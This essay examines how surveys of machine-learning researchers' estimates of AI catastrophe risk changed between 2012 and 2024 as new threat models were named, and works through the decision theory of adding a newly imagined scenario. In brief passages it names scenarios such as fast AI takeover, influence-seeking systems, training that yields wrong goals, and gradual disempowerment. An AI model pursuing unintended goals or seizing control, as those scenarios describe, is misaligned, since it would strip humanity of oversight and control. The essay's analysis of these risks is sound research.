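# How estimates of AI catastrophe risk changed as new failure modes were named

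## What a before-and-after comparison of risk estimates requires

Estimates of AI catastrophe risk are the probabilities people assign to advanced artificial intelligence killing, or permanently disempowering, a large part or all of humanity. Researchers, forecasters and public figures have given these estimates in surveys, tournaments and interviews since the early 2010s. Over the same years, writers described new ways the catastrophe could happen. Early accounts centred on a single machine that becomes more powerful than its makers. Later ones added economies that gradually stop needing people, and small groups of humans who use AI to seize a state. This raises the question of how each new description affected the estimates.

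One long series of estimates comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the 2016 round, in which machine-learning researchers divided their probability among five long-run effects of human-level AI, from extremely good to extremely bad. The median for "Extremely Bad (e.g., human extinction)" was 5%. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) reports the same median six years later, after several new catastrophe scenarios had been described.

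An unchanged median has several possible explanations. The researchers may have read the new scenarios and found no reason to revise their estimates, or they may have raised one probability and lowered another. Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, opened by arguing that the older picture of a sudden machine takeover was probably wrong, so a reader who agreed could shift probability from the old scenario to his and keep the total the same. It is also possible that most of the sample never encountered the new scenarios. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5% for extinction or something similar, the same as the whole group. That result is consistent with respondents never having encountered the scenarios, but it fits equally well with their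 having read them without changing their estimates.

A median can also stay the same while many answers on either side of it change. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports that the mean for "extremely bad" rose from 9% to 14% between the same two rounds.

### Credences, threat models and awareness

A credence is the probability that a person assigns to a claim. A threat model, also called a risk scenario or failure mode, is a specific account of how AI could cause a catastrophe. Aggregate risk is the total probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by any route. AI Impacts' *Scenarios and supporting arguments* lists four broad scenarios: AI agents with bad goals take control of the future, AI empowers malicious people, someone misuses a powerful new technology by mistake, and AI speeds up destructive competition. Aggregate risk covers all four, plus any routes no one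 has thought of yet.

If the scenarios T₁ to Tₙ do not overlap, and R stands for every route that is not on the list, then

P(catastrophe) = P(T₁) + … + P(Tₙ) + P(R).

How a new threat model affects this sum depends on what the estimate already covered. Someone who had assigned no probability to R and finds the new scenario plausible should add a term for it, which raises the total. Someone who had assigned some probability to R can move part of it to the new scenario without changing the total. Some new threat models only add detail to a scenario already on the list. For instance, work on "learned optimization" explains how training could produce a system with the wrong goals, which is a step in the first of AI Impacts' four scenarios. An unchanged total can therefore be the correct response to a new idea, and does not prove that people ignored it.

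People who write threat models sometimes disagree about where one ends and the next begins. In the comments on Christiano's post, the researcher Wei Dai listed five scenarios that he thought the post left out or didn't make salient. Christiano treated two of them as factors that would worsen his own scenario and the other three as separate problems. Dai replied that he was not sure he understood the distinction and that he would have put at least two of the five in the opposite category.

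Awareness growth means coming to consider a possibility that one had not considered before, which differs from learning a fact. Suppose a woman comes out of a railway station and finds her bicycle gone. She thinks there is an 80% chance that a thief took it and a 20% chance that her brother, who has a key to the lock, borrowed it. If her brother rings from another city, she learns a fact that rules out one explanation, and the other takes all the probability. Suppose instead that a passer-by mentions that the council removes bicycles from those railings. She still doesn't know what happened to hers, but she now has a third explanation, and the first two already add up to 100%. The usual rule for learning from evidence redistributes probability among possibilities already on the list, and it does not cover adding a new one. One proposal is to shrink the 80% and the 20% by the same factor,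 which keeps their ratio at four to one.

Real cases are seldom this simple. If the passer-by adds that a council lorry came past an hour ago, the woman learns of a new possibility and gets evidence for it at the same time. Published threat models nearly always combine the two, because their authors argue for the scenarios they describe. If a reader's estimate then rises, the cause may be the novelty of the scenario, the argument, or both.

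### What counts as the catastrophe

"AI catastrophe" can refer to several outcomes. The narrowest is human extinction. Since 2022 ESPAI has also included a broader outcome, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which covers a future where people survive but no longer decide anything important. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and practised forecasters, asked in late spring about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article.

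Extinction is a special case of both mass death and disempowerment, so nobody can coherently give it a higher probability than either one. Neither mass death nor disempowerment includes the other, so either could be the more probable of the two. For example, an engineered plague that kills a fifth of humanity and leaves the survivors in charge counts only as mass death, while a permanent loss of control in which nobody is killed counts only as disempowerment.

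The outcome a question asks about determines which threat models can affect the answers. A reader could find the idea of gradual disempowerment fully convincing and still not change her probability of extinction. Something like this may have happened with *What failure looks like*. Dylan Matthews, writing about it for Vox, took its first half to describe human irrelevance and "not precisely" extinction. Carl Shulman quoted that passage in the comments and objected to it. For readers who learned of the scenario through Vox, it was relevant to disempowerment much more than to extinction.

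ESPAI's original category is vaguer than either. Grace wrote that its level of badness seemed ambiguous in retrospect, so she added explicit questions in 2022. The median was 5% for extinction or disempowerment from AI advances in general, and 10% for the same outcome from human inability to control AI. The second event is part of the first, so it cannot be more probable. Different random subsets of respondents answered the two questions, so individual respondents may not have contradicted themselves. AI Impacts suggests the cause was either noise or the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging a description more likely because it fits a familiar picture. Whatever the cause, the medians for two wordings in the same summer differed by five percentage points, as much as the 2016 median itself. For the same reason, the 2% that Zhang and colleagues got in 2019 with a similar but reworded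 question does not belong in a series between the 5% medians from 2016 and 2022.

Some figures that circulate as risk estimates are not probabilities of a catastrophe. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano said that failure to align AI makes the future perhaps 10% or 20% worse in expectation. That figure is the share of the future's value lost, averaged over worlds where things go well and worlds where they do not. He said that the number was unconditional, and that he would expect a drop close to 100% if he knew people had got alignment maximally wrong. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 survey of computational linguists in which 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. That 36% is a share of respondents, and the survey item did not measure how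 probable any of them thought the catastrophe was.

Estimates also need the same time limit to be comparable. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put human extinction from AI at more than 10% "within the next decade". The summary at the head of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changed this to "this decade", which shortens the period from ten years to about four. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites two more researchers' figures. Geoffrey Irving's estimate of about 50% for extinction is cited without a time horizon, while Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Ranking the three estimates from cautious to alarmed would be a mistake, because each is the probability of a different event.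 Christiano's warning that month, reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026), used a different outcome, "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", and a different horizon, "the very near term".

An estimate of risk by a fixed date also changes when expected timing changes. If someone thinks that human-level AI, once it exists, carries a 10% chance of rapid catastrophe, ignores the danger from weaker systems, and gives human-level AI a 40% chance of arriving by 2050, her probability of catastrophe by 2050 is 0.4 × 0.1, or 4%. If recent progress then convinces her that the chance of arrival is 70%, her estimate rises to 7%, even though she has learned of no new threat model and thinks the technology is no more dangerous than before. Actual forecasts of arrival have moved a good deal. The year by which ESPAI respondents collectively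 give human-level AI an even chance went from 2061 in the 2016 round to 2042 in the 2024 round, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the latest results.

ESPAI's "extremely bad" question largely avoids this problem. It has no deadline, and it asks respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point. Its 5% estimate therefore applies only if such machines exist. Comparing it with an unconditional estimate would require multiplying it by the chance that they ever exist, then adding any risk from less capable systems.

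### Who answers, and how often

Even when the wording is identical, interpreting a change in the answers requires knowing who gave them. ESPAI is mainly a repeated cross-section, meaning that a new sample answers the same question in each round. The 2016 round went to authors from two 2015 machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. In 2022 AI Impacts wrote to authors from the 2021 meetings of the same two conferences and got 738 replies. In 2023 it widened the pool to six publication venues and got 2,778 replies.

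The weakness of this design is the composition effect, a change in the group's average caused by a change in who is in the group. If half of a hundred respondents say 2% and half say 20%, their mean is 11%. If the next sample has eighty people who say 2% and twenty who say 20%, the mean falls to 5.6% even though nobody has changed their mind. This could easily happen in machine learning. The median respondent in 2016 had been in the field for six years, the same length as the gap before the next round, and many authors at the 2021 conferences may not have been researchers when the first questionnaire went out. Changes in where researchers publish can also shift the sample more subtly. Portfolio reports that the team behind the 2024 round thinks the survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the venues it samples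 from.

In a panel, the same people answer the same question more than once, which shows whether individuals changed their answers, though someone's answer can change even if their view hasn't. AI Impacts attempted this alongside the 2022 round. It contacted everyone who had completed the 2016 survey or the 2019 follow-up by Zhang and colleagues, and gave them the questions they had received before. But people drop out of panels, those who stay may be the ones who care most about the subject, and the first questionnaire can prompt someone to read about it. A panel alone also doesn't show why someone's answer changed.

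A one-off survey, such as that of the computational linguists, records one group's views at one date, so there are no earlier answers to compare them with. Its organisers can ask respondents what they used to think, but the answers depend on memory. They can also compare respondents who know a given scenario with those who do not, but people who seek out accounts of AI catastrophe probably already differed from the others.

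### When the scenarios got their names

A comparison needs a date on which "before" ends. The namings that matter most for the record of estimates are these:

- 2014: fast takeover. In the scenario that readers chiefly associate with Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, an AI system improves rapidly and gains a decisive advantage over humanity.
- 17 March 2019: "what failure looks like". Christiano describes a loss of control in two parts, as AI systems pursue measurable stand-ins for what people want and as influence-seeking systems spread.
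- 2019: learned optimization. Training produces a model that itself searches for ways to reach a goal, and the goal is not the one its developers intended.
- 31 March 2021: multipolar failure. Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* tells of automated companies that compete until they use up resources humans need to survive, with no single culprit.
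- 2021–22: goal misgeneralization. A system stays competent in new surroundings but pursues a goal that only coincided with the intended one in training.
- 2025: gradual disempowerment. People lose influence step by step as AI takes over their economic, political and cultural roles.
- 2025: AI-enabled coups. A small group uses AI to seize power over a state.

These dates show when each idea was named, and an idea can be much older than its name. Grace and colleagues trace the "intelligence explosion", the runaway improvement behind the fast-takeover scenario, to a 1960s paper by the mathematician I. J. Good. Critch credits several predecessors, including the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote in 2016 about an "ascended economy" of companies that run without humans and come to disregard human values. Anyone who had read Alexander closely already knew most of this idea before it was named in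 2021.

Wide awareness comes later still, if at all, and the version that spreads may differ from what the author wrote. Vox took Christiano's word "influence" to mean social influence, but he meant, among other things, control of the military, and he conceded in the comments that the word had probably given people the wrong idea. The Bloomberg article that Insider.gr carried suggests that fears of AI catastrophe may have reached the general public only in the summer of 2026, twelve years after Bostrom's book. A safety researcher who follows the forums could have read Christiano's scenario within days, while a conference author with other interests might have heard of it years later or never.

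The timing of ESPAI's rounds allows few before-and-after comparisons. Bostrom's book came out before the first round, in May and June 2016, so ESPAI has no estimates from before the book. The fourth round, in December 2024, came before gradual disempowerment and AI-enabled coups had those names. The naming of goal misgeneralization began before the summer 2022 round and continued after it. Only the two accounts from 2019 and Critch's from 2021 fall entirely between rounds, and all three fall in the same six-year gap. If the 5% estimate had changed over those years, the survey dates alone could not have shown which of the three accounts caused the change.

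## What probability theory says about adding a new scenario

Even if a survey had reached the same people just before and just after a scenario was named, judging their answers would require a standard for how a reasonable person's probabilities should change when she first hears of a possibility. Bayesian probability theory is the usual standard for learning, but its central rule applies only to possibilities she has already considered.

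### Why ordinary updating does not apply

The central rule is conditionalisation. When someone learns that E is true, her new probability for any claim B becomes her old probability for B given E:

P_new(B) = P(B | E) = P(B and E) / P(E).

In the bicycle example, E is "my brother did not take it", which the woman learns when her brother calls. She had given 80% to a thief and 80% to E, so dividing the first by the second makes her certain that a thief took the bicycle. She had both numbers before the call. She had no earlier probability for removal by the council, and setting it to zero doesn't help. "The council took it, and E" can never be more probable than "the council took it", so the probability stays at zero whatever she learns.

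In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson split conditionalisation into two requirements: the learner becomes certain of what she has learned, and she leaves every probability conditional on it unchanged. Richard Jeffrey dropped the requirement of certainty to allow for evidence that only makes a claim more or less probable, but his version, like the original, redistributes probability over a fixed set of possibilities. Most proposals for growing awareness try to keep the conservative part of the rule, which is that a person should not change beliefs that her new experience doesn't bear on.

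### The ratio rule and its axioms

*Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2013) is the most developed proposal of this kind. The two economists infer beliefs from choices instead of asking people for probabilities. Their theory starts with a list of acts a person could take and a list of consequences those acts could have. A "state" specifies which consequence each act would bring, so two acts and two consequences make four states. The person ranks bets on these states. If her rankings satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, which amount to ranking bets by their average value to her, only one set of probabilities fits them.

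Two further axioms connect her rankings before and after her awareness grows. Under the axiom of invariant risk preferences, her ranking of lotteries with known odds and familiar prizes stays the same. If she preferred a sure £40 to a coin toss for £100 before she knew that councils remove bicycles, she still prefers it afterwards. Under awareness consistency, discovering new states should not change her preference between two bets whose payments differ only in the old states.

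The ratio rule follows from these axioms, as the bicycle example shows. Suppose the woman can choose between a bet that pays £10 if a thief took the bicycle and one that pays £40 if her brother did. At probabilities of 80% and 20%, each bet is worth £8 on average, so for small stakes she should be indifferent. After the passer-by mentions the council, suppose both bets pay nothing if the council took the bicycle. By awareness consistency she is still indifferent, so 10 × P′(thief) = 40 × P′(brother), where P′ is her new probability, and the thief is still four times as likely as the brother. Invariant risk preferences ensures that the sums of money keep their relative value to her, so her probabilities can still be inferred from her indifference.

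For any two old events A and B to which she gave some probability, the general rule is

P′(A) / P′(B) = P(A) / P(B).

Under reverse Bayesianism, someone who gives the new possibilities a total probability g multiplies the probability of every old state by 1 − g. The name comes from the comparison with ordinary learning, which removes states and scales up the probabilities of the remaining ones by a common factor.

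Later work showed that the rule needs fewer assumptions. Dominiak and Tserenjigmid (2018), in *Belief consistency and invariant risk preferences*, proved that invariant risk preferences need not be assumed separately, because it follows from awareness consistency and the expected-utility axioms. Karni and Vierø (2015), in *Probabilistic Sophistication and Reverse Bayesianism*, derived the same ratio rule for people who hold coherent probabilities but violate expected utility in other ways, as many subjects in experiments do. Pointing to those violations is therefore not enough to refute the rule. A critic has to explain why a new possibility should change someone's preferences among bets on the old ones. Whether people actually keep the ratios constant is a question for experiments.

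### Expansion and refinement

Awareness can grow by expansion, when a person thinks of a possibility incompatible with all those on her list, or by refinement, when she splits an old possibility into finer ones. Richard Bradley defended the ratio rule for both in *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2017). *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (Mahtani 2020) sets out his weather example. Someone thinks that tomorrow will be cloudy, rainy, snowy or sunny, and either cold or hot, which makes eight prospects. If she then considers whether it will be humid, each of the eight splits in two. On Bradley's view, a 20% credence in "cold and cloudy" should stay at 20%, now divided between a humid and a non-humid version. If she instead realizes that tomorrow may be misty, and mist excludes the other four kinds of weather, she has to take probability from the old prospects. But if she thought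 "rainy and cold" four times as likely as "snowy and cold", she should still think so.

In Karni and Vierø's setting, a new consequence expands the set of states and a new act refines it. Their example of a new consequence is syphilis, which Europeans did not know as a result of sex until the voyages to the Americas. Their example of a new act is the nuclear chain reaction. People already knew about electricity and explosions, but each old state now had to specify what a chain reaction would produce, so it split into several.

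Karni and Vierø also cover the case where a person comes to accept an outcome they had dismissed as impossible, which is easy to confuse with awareness growth. French doctors in Panama stood hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants out, and did not conceive that the water could spread yellow fever by letting mosquitoes breed in it. In the theory, accepting such a link raises the probability of an existing state from zero, and the same proportional formula applies. A reader who had dismissed an AI risk scenario as impossible could therefore end up with the same probabilities as one who had never imagined it.

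### A worked example

A forecaster might give 6% to scenario A, 2% to scenario B, 2% to a catch-all that covers every other route to catastrophe, and 90% to no catastrophe. Her aggregate risk is 10%. She then reads about a new scenario, G, and finds it plausible. Her new numbers depend on which of these four probabilities she lowers to give G a probability of its own.

| | Before | G comes out of the catch-all | G is wholly new | G comes out of "no catastrophe" |
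|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario A | 6% | 6% | 5.7% | 6% |
| Scenario B | 2% | 2% | 1.9% | 2% |
| Catch-all | 2% | 1% | 1.9% | 2% |
| Scenario G | not listed | 1% | 5% | 5% |
| No catastrophe | 90% | 90% | 85.5% | 85% |
| **Aggregate risk** | **10%** | **10%** | **14.5%** | **15%** |

If she had kept 2% as a catch-all for routes she could not name, G may be one of those routes. In the table she refines the catch-all by moving half of it to G, and aggregate risk stays at 10%.

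If G lies outside everything she had considered, adding it is an expansion. If she gives G 5%, she multiplies each old probability by 0.95. The three old entries for catastrophe fall from a combined 10% to 9.5%, and G brings the total to 14.5%.

G's probability can also come from futures she had already imagined and counted as acceptable. For example, she may have pictured a world in which machines run companies and ministries while people live comfortably. If considering G convinces her that people in such a world would have lost control for good, and her definition of catastrophe includes permanent disempowerment, she moves 5% from "no catastrophe" to "catastrophe" and aggregate risk rises to 15%. Her probability for each particular future stays the same, but she now counts more of them as catastrophic.

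Scenario A remains three times as likely as scenario B in every column. The rule fixes that ratio but not the change in aggregate risk. Even for a wholly new scenario, that change depends on the scenario's probability, which the rule doesn't determine. If aggregate risk was r and the new scenario has probability g, the new aggregate is r + g(1 − r). Starting from 10%, a g of 0.5% gives 10.45% and a g of 20% gives 28%. If the wholly new possibility is a good outcome, such as the success of a safety method nobody had thought of, the same rescaling lowers aggregate risk. A new good outcome with a probability of 5% would lower it from 10% to 9.5%.

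Karni and Vierø acknowledge that their theory does not predict the probability of the new events. They answer that ordinary Bayesianism has a similar gap, since it specifies how to revise a starting probability but not what that probability should be. In *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021) try to narrow the gap in Karni and Vierø's theory by adding an assumption that further restricts the revised probabilities.

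The rule does not require the ratio of aggregate risk to "no catastrophe" to stay constant. In the table, that ratio changes from 10 to 90 to 14.5 to 85.5 when G is wholly new, even though the forecaster follows the rule exactly. Steele and Stefánsson state the rule only for basic propositions, which excludes pairs made of a claim and its negation. If such a pair had to keep its ratio, neither probability could change when a scenario was added. Answers to a question about aggregate risk alone, such as ESPAI's, therefore cannot test the rule. A test on AI data would need separate probabilities for at least two old scenarios.

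### Deciding where the new scenario belongs

The choice between the columns affects aggregate risk more than the ratio rule does. Mahtani uses two stories with the same structure to argue that no formal version of the rule can determine which column to use.

In one example, you are staying in a flat that your friend Bob, a tenant, shares with his landlord. You hear singing from the shower and assign a 50% probability to the landlord and 50% to Bob. Bob is the only tenant you have thought of, so you also assign 50% to "a tenant is singing". Then you realize there may be another tenant. Most people would now lower the probabilities for the landlord and Bob slightly and keep them equal, so the total for "a tenant is singing" would rise above 50%.

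In the other, someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. You give 50% to heads and 50% to tails, and therefore 50% to "the lion lands face up". You then learn that some of these coins show Stonehenge on the tails side. This time the total for tails should stay at 50%, and the probability you give to Stonehenge should come entirely from the lion's 50%.

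An unrestricted ratio rule fails in both stories. "Bob" and "a tenant" began with the same probability, so a constant ratio would keep them equal and leave the other tenant with zero. In a 2019 version of *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson limited the rule to cases where the new awareness is evidentially irrelevant to the two old events. A new possibility that excludes both events meets this condition. Mahtani shows that the limited rule works for the flat but gives the wrong answer for the coin. Stonehenge excludes both heads and the lion, so the limited rule keeps those two equal, and heads falls below 50% just because the other side might show a different picture.

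Whether a new scenario should raise a forecaster's total risk estimate depends on how she arrived at it. Suppose her estimate is 10%. She may have estimated the whole category directly, for instance by asking how often a species keeps control after something more capable appears. Her 10% then covers every scenario, just as the 50% for tails covers every way a fair coin can land tails, and a new scenario should change only how she divides it. Or she may have added up the scenarios she knew. In that case her total was too low because it left out the others, as the total for "a tenant" did, and a new scenario should raise it. Readers can't tell from the 10% alone which method she used, so leaving the total unchanged could be correct for her and a mistake for someone else who also started at 10%.

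Mahtani traces the difference between her stories to attitudes people have towards possibilities they have not consciously considered. Bradley holds that a person can form attitudes only towards propositions she is aware of. Mahtani replies with two versions of the flat. In the first, you are visiting communal accommodation for the first time; in the second, you are a close friend of both men and know their small flat well. You have not thought about another tenant in either version, but discovering one would mildly surprise you in the first and astonish you in the second. She thinks the best explanation is that you already had some disposition towards the possibility, and that this disposition should guide your new probabilities. This is plausible for everyday examples, and it suggests that a forecaster who has just read about G could ask whether it would have astonished her to learn a year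 ago that something like G would happen. It helps less with radically new concepts, which Mahtani leaves out of her account.

Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, responds to Mahtani's cases by dividing awareness growth into two stages. A person first revises her map of the possibilities, then extends her probabilities to the revised map. In the worked example, she chooses a column in the first stage, and the ratio rule could apply only after that.

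Researchers also disagree about whether anything is ever wholly new. De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that orthodox Bayesianism can accommodate awareness growth, because becoming aware means drawing finer distinctions within what one already believed. On this "refinement view", the forecaster's old probabilities already covered G, even if she had no words for it. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that a person can make good sense of a catch-all whose contents she cannot describe. They accept that someone may assign a probability to "something else", but deny that rationality obviously requires it. The 2013 theory did not cover people who expect to discover things they have not thought of, though later versions do, as *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) notes.

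### When a new scenario is evidence about the old ones

Steele and Stefánsson challenge the ratio rule more directly than Mahtani does. They argue that learning of a new possibility can give a person reason to favour one old possibility over another. In one of their examples, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late, and you become convinced that they are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which hadn't occurred to you. You now think an affair less likely, both in absolute terms and relative to the old possibility that they are just warm friends. Similarly, in one of their examples from science, learning of special relativity gave physicists reason to change the relative odds of older claims about whether the measured speed of light depends on the observer's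 motion.

Steele and Stefánsson also give a counterexample for refinement. A filmgoer has considered whether tonight's film at the local cinema is a thriller or a comedy. She then realises that its language may be easy or difficult. She expects easy language because she thinks the owner is simple-minded, and she associates easy language with thrillers, so she now considers a thriller more likely, relative to a comedy, than she did before. A defender of the rule could answer that she already knew about the owner and is only correcting sloppy reasoning. Steele and Stefánsson reply that she could not have made this inference earlier because she had not thought of language difficulty.

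Another defence of the rule separates two steps. The person first makes room for the new possibility while keeping the old ratios, then changes those ratios after learning something in the ordinary way. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) develops a model of this sort, in which beliefs measured after the discovery reflect both steps, so the measured ratios can change even for someone who obeys the rule. Steele and Stefánsson object that in their examples the person gets no further evidence after the first step, so the extra learning looks like something added to save the rule.

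That objection carries less weight for published threat models, because a paper usually includes arguments along with the scenario. Suppose the forecaster gives a wholly new scenario G 5%, as before, and the paper's arguments also convince her that scenario A is only half as likely relative to everything else as she had thought. Adding G lowers A to 5.7%. Halving A and rescaling all the entries to total 100% then gives A about 2.9%, B 2.0%, the catch-all 2.0% and G 5.1%, for an aggregate risk of about 12%. A is now one and a half times as likely as B instead of three times. But an observer who sees only her estimates before and after cannot separate the two steps, and could make almost any change in the ratio fit the rule by assuming a suitable argument.

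Two of the rule's original defenders have since loosened it. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020), in *Reverse Bayesianism: A Generalization*, allow a discovery to rule out old states as well as add new ones. Their example is an injured athlete who is sure he can't compete until next year without a painkiller, but thinks taking it would give him an even chance of competing next month. He then discovers that the drug is highly addictive, so taking it would rule out competing next month and might end his career, which he had not considered. In their version, the ratio rule applies only among the old states that remain possible.

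In the worked example, suppose G is wholly new at 5% and the same discovery shows that scenario B cannot happen. The remaining old entries, which total 98%, are scaled down to 95%. A becomes about 5.8%, the catch-all 1.9% and "no catastrophe" 87.2%, so aggregate risk is about 12.8% instead of 14.5%. If G is given only 1%, aggregate risk falls to about 9.1%, which is lower than before the discovery even though the forecaster has added a new route to catastrophe. Aggregate risk stays the same if G is given 2%, the probability B had before.

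Karni and colleagues make an exception only for hypotheses that evidence refutes outright, and they require the probabilities of all the remaining hypotheses to keep the same ratios. They justify the exception by arguing that evidence can refute a hypothesis but can only support one, never establish it. Threat models rarely refute each other outright. Papers in this field often make an older scenario look less likely without making it impossible, and the generalization by Karni and colleagues does not cover that case. Christiano's *What failure looks like*, which opens by arguing against the sudden takeover, is one example.

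An argument against an old scenario is a legitimate reason to change its probability relative to the others. So is a new account of how a scenario could come about. For example, work on learned optimization may convince a reader that training produces systems with the wrong goals more easily than she had thought. This gives her a reason to raise the probability of a takeover by such systems, but not that of deliberate misuse of AI. The ratio may also change because one scenario would pre-empt another. A reader might think that a group that used AI to seize a state would then restrict everyone else's access to AI. She should then take more of this new scenario's probability from futures in which unchecked competition causes the catastrophe than from futures in which an engineered plague does.

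A new scenario G gives no reason to change the ratio between the probabilities of A and B if it is irrelevant to which of them is more likely. For example, the slow loss of human influence over the economy may be irrelevant to whether terrorists or careless laboratories are the more likely source of an engineered plague. If so, the ratio between those two probabilities should stay the same, even if the estimate of total risk changes.

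Reported ratios can also change because the boundaries between scenarios have moved. Suppose coups made up half of the forecaster's 2% for B, the misuse of AI. When AI-enabled coups become a separate scenario, she reports 1% for coups and 1% for the rest of B. Her reported probability for A goes from three times that of B to six times, although she has not changed her mind about how likely any outcome is.

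## Repeated surveys of machine-learning researchers, 2012 to 2024

Surveys of machine-learning researchers are the longest-running record of AI risk estimates, with six rounds between 2012 and 2024, four of them from ESPAI. Most of their questions about catastrophe concern aggregate risk, so the answers can show whether estimates of total risk changed but cannot be used to test the ratio rule. A few questions cover particular arguments and scenarios.

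### The surveys of 2012 to 2019

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran the first survey in 2012 and 2013 and published it as *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. They invited 549 people from four groups, and 170 (31%) replied. They asked respondents to assume that machines will at some point do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and to divide 100% among five long-run effects on humanity, the worst of which was "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". Respondents gave this option 18% on average. The average was 24% among participants in conferences on artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a human's) and 8% among the 29 respondents from a list of the hundred most-cited AI authors.

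A gap that wide shows how badly changes in who is surveyed could distort a long series. The mean in ESPAI's first round, in 2016, was 9%, which suggests that worry halved in about three years if compared with Müller and Bostrom's overall 18%, but hardly changed if compared with the 8% from the most-cited authors in their survey. That group probably resembles conference authors more closely than the general-intelligence enthusiasts do. Müller and Bostrom's survey is also the only round from before *Superintelligence* came out, so comparing 8% with 9% is the closest this series comes to a before-and-after test of that book. The test is weak because the 8% comes from 29 replies, and one person answering 100% instead of 0% would have moved the mean by more than three points.

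For the 2016 round of ESPAI, AI Impacts and its academic partners wrote to the 1,634 researchers who had published at the 2015 meetings of NeurIPS and ICML, two large machine-learning conferences, and 352 (21%) replied. The question followed Müller and Bostrom's format but gave human extinction, not existential catastrophe, as the example of an extremely bad outcome. Grace and colleagues report median answers of 20%, 25%, 20%, 10% and 5% for the five outcomes, ordered from best to worst. Each respondent's answers had to total 100%, but the medians total only 80% because they were calculated separately for each outcome. The 5% is therefore the median for the worst outcome alone, and there may be no respondent who gave all five median answers.

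Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran a similar survey in the autumn of 2019, among authors from the 2018 meetings of the same two conferences. About 17% of those invited replied. Grace notes that the question behind their 2% median was not identical to ESPAI's. One difference is that Zhang and colleagues described machines that do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them, while ESPAI described machines that outdo human workers at every task. Respondents could think the more capable machines more dangerous, so the drop from 5% to 2% and the later return to 5% may reflect the different descriptions rather than a change of opinion.

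Zhang and colleagues also resurveyed a small group of people who had answered in 2016. The year by which this group gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of existing moved from 2062 to 2076, a change that was not statistically significant. Christiano's *What failure looks like* and the work on learned optimization both appeared between the two questionnaires, so resurveying the same people could in principle show whether individuals raised their risk estimates afterwards. But Zhang and colleagues emphasise the change in timing, and someone who expects human-level AI fourteen years later may think it just as dangerous as before. Testing for a change in risk estimates would require each person's two answers about catastrophe and a record of which scenarios they had come across in between.

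### ESPAI from 2022 to 2024

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the ESPAI questions as nearly identical across the first three rounds, which began in 2016. In the "extremely bad" question, respondents assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist and say how positive or negative they "expect the overall impact of this to be" for humanity in the long run.

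In 2022, AI Impacts added direct questions about extinction or disempowerment. In the general version, the cause is "future AI advances", and in the loss-of-control version, it is human inability to control advanced AI systems. A version added in 2023 differs from the general one only in having a 100-year limit.

| Question | Round | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome | 2016 | 5% | 9% |
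| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome | 2022 | 5% | 14% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome | 2023 | 5% | 9% |
| Extinction or disempowerment, general version | 2022 | 5% | 15.7% |
| Extinction or disempowerment, general version | 2023 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Extinction or disempowerment, general version | 2024 | 10% | 18.3% |
| Extinction or disempowerment, loss of control | 2022 | 10% | 20.5% |
| Extinction or disempowerment, loss of control | 2023 | 10% | 19.4% |
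| Extinction or disempowerment, within 100 years | 2023 | 5% | 14.4% |

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and thousands of people signed two open letters about AI safety, one of which explicitly mentioned extinction. Most respondents must have heard the claim that AI could end humanity more often in October 2023 than in the summer of 2022. Grace and colleagues found that the forecast date for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047, after moving by only one year in the previous six, so the survey can detect changes of opinion. Yet the medians on both extinction questions did not change, and the means moved by about a percentage point or less, in opposite directions. Most of the publicity, however, was about the danger in general, and few headlines described a new way it could come about.

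On the "extremely bad" question, by contrast, the share of respondents who put at least 10% on such an outcome fell from 48% to 38% over the same period, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%, its 2016 level. The 2022 result may have been an outlier, or respondents may have moved towards the middle of the scale. Grace and colleagues report that the average probability of extremely good outcomes also fell slightly, which fits the second explanation. A respondent who shifts probability from both ends to "on balance good" gives a lower answer for "extremely bad", but the direct questions about extinction offer no intermediate outcomes.

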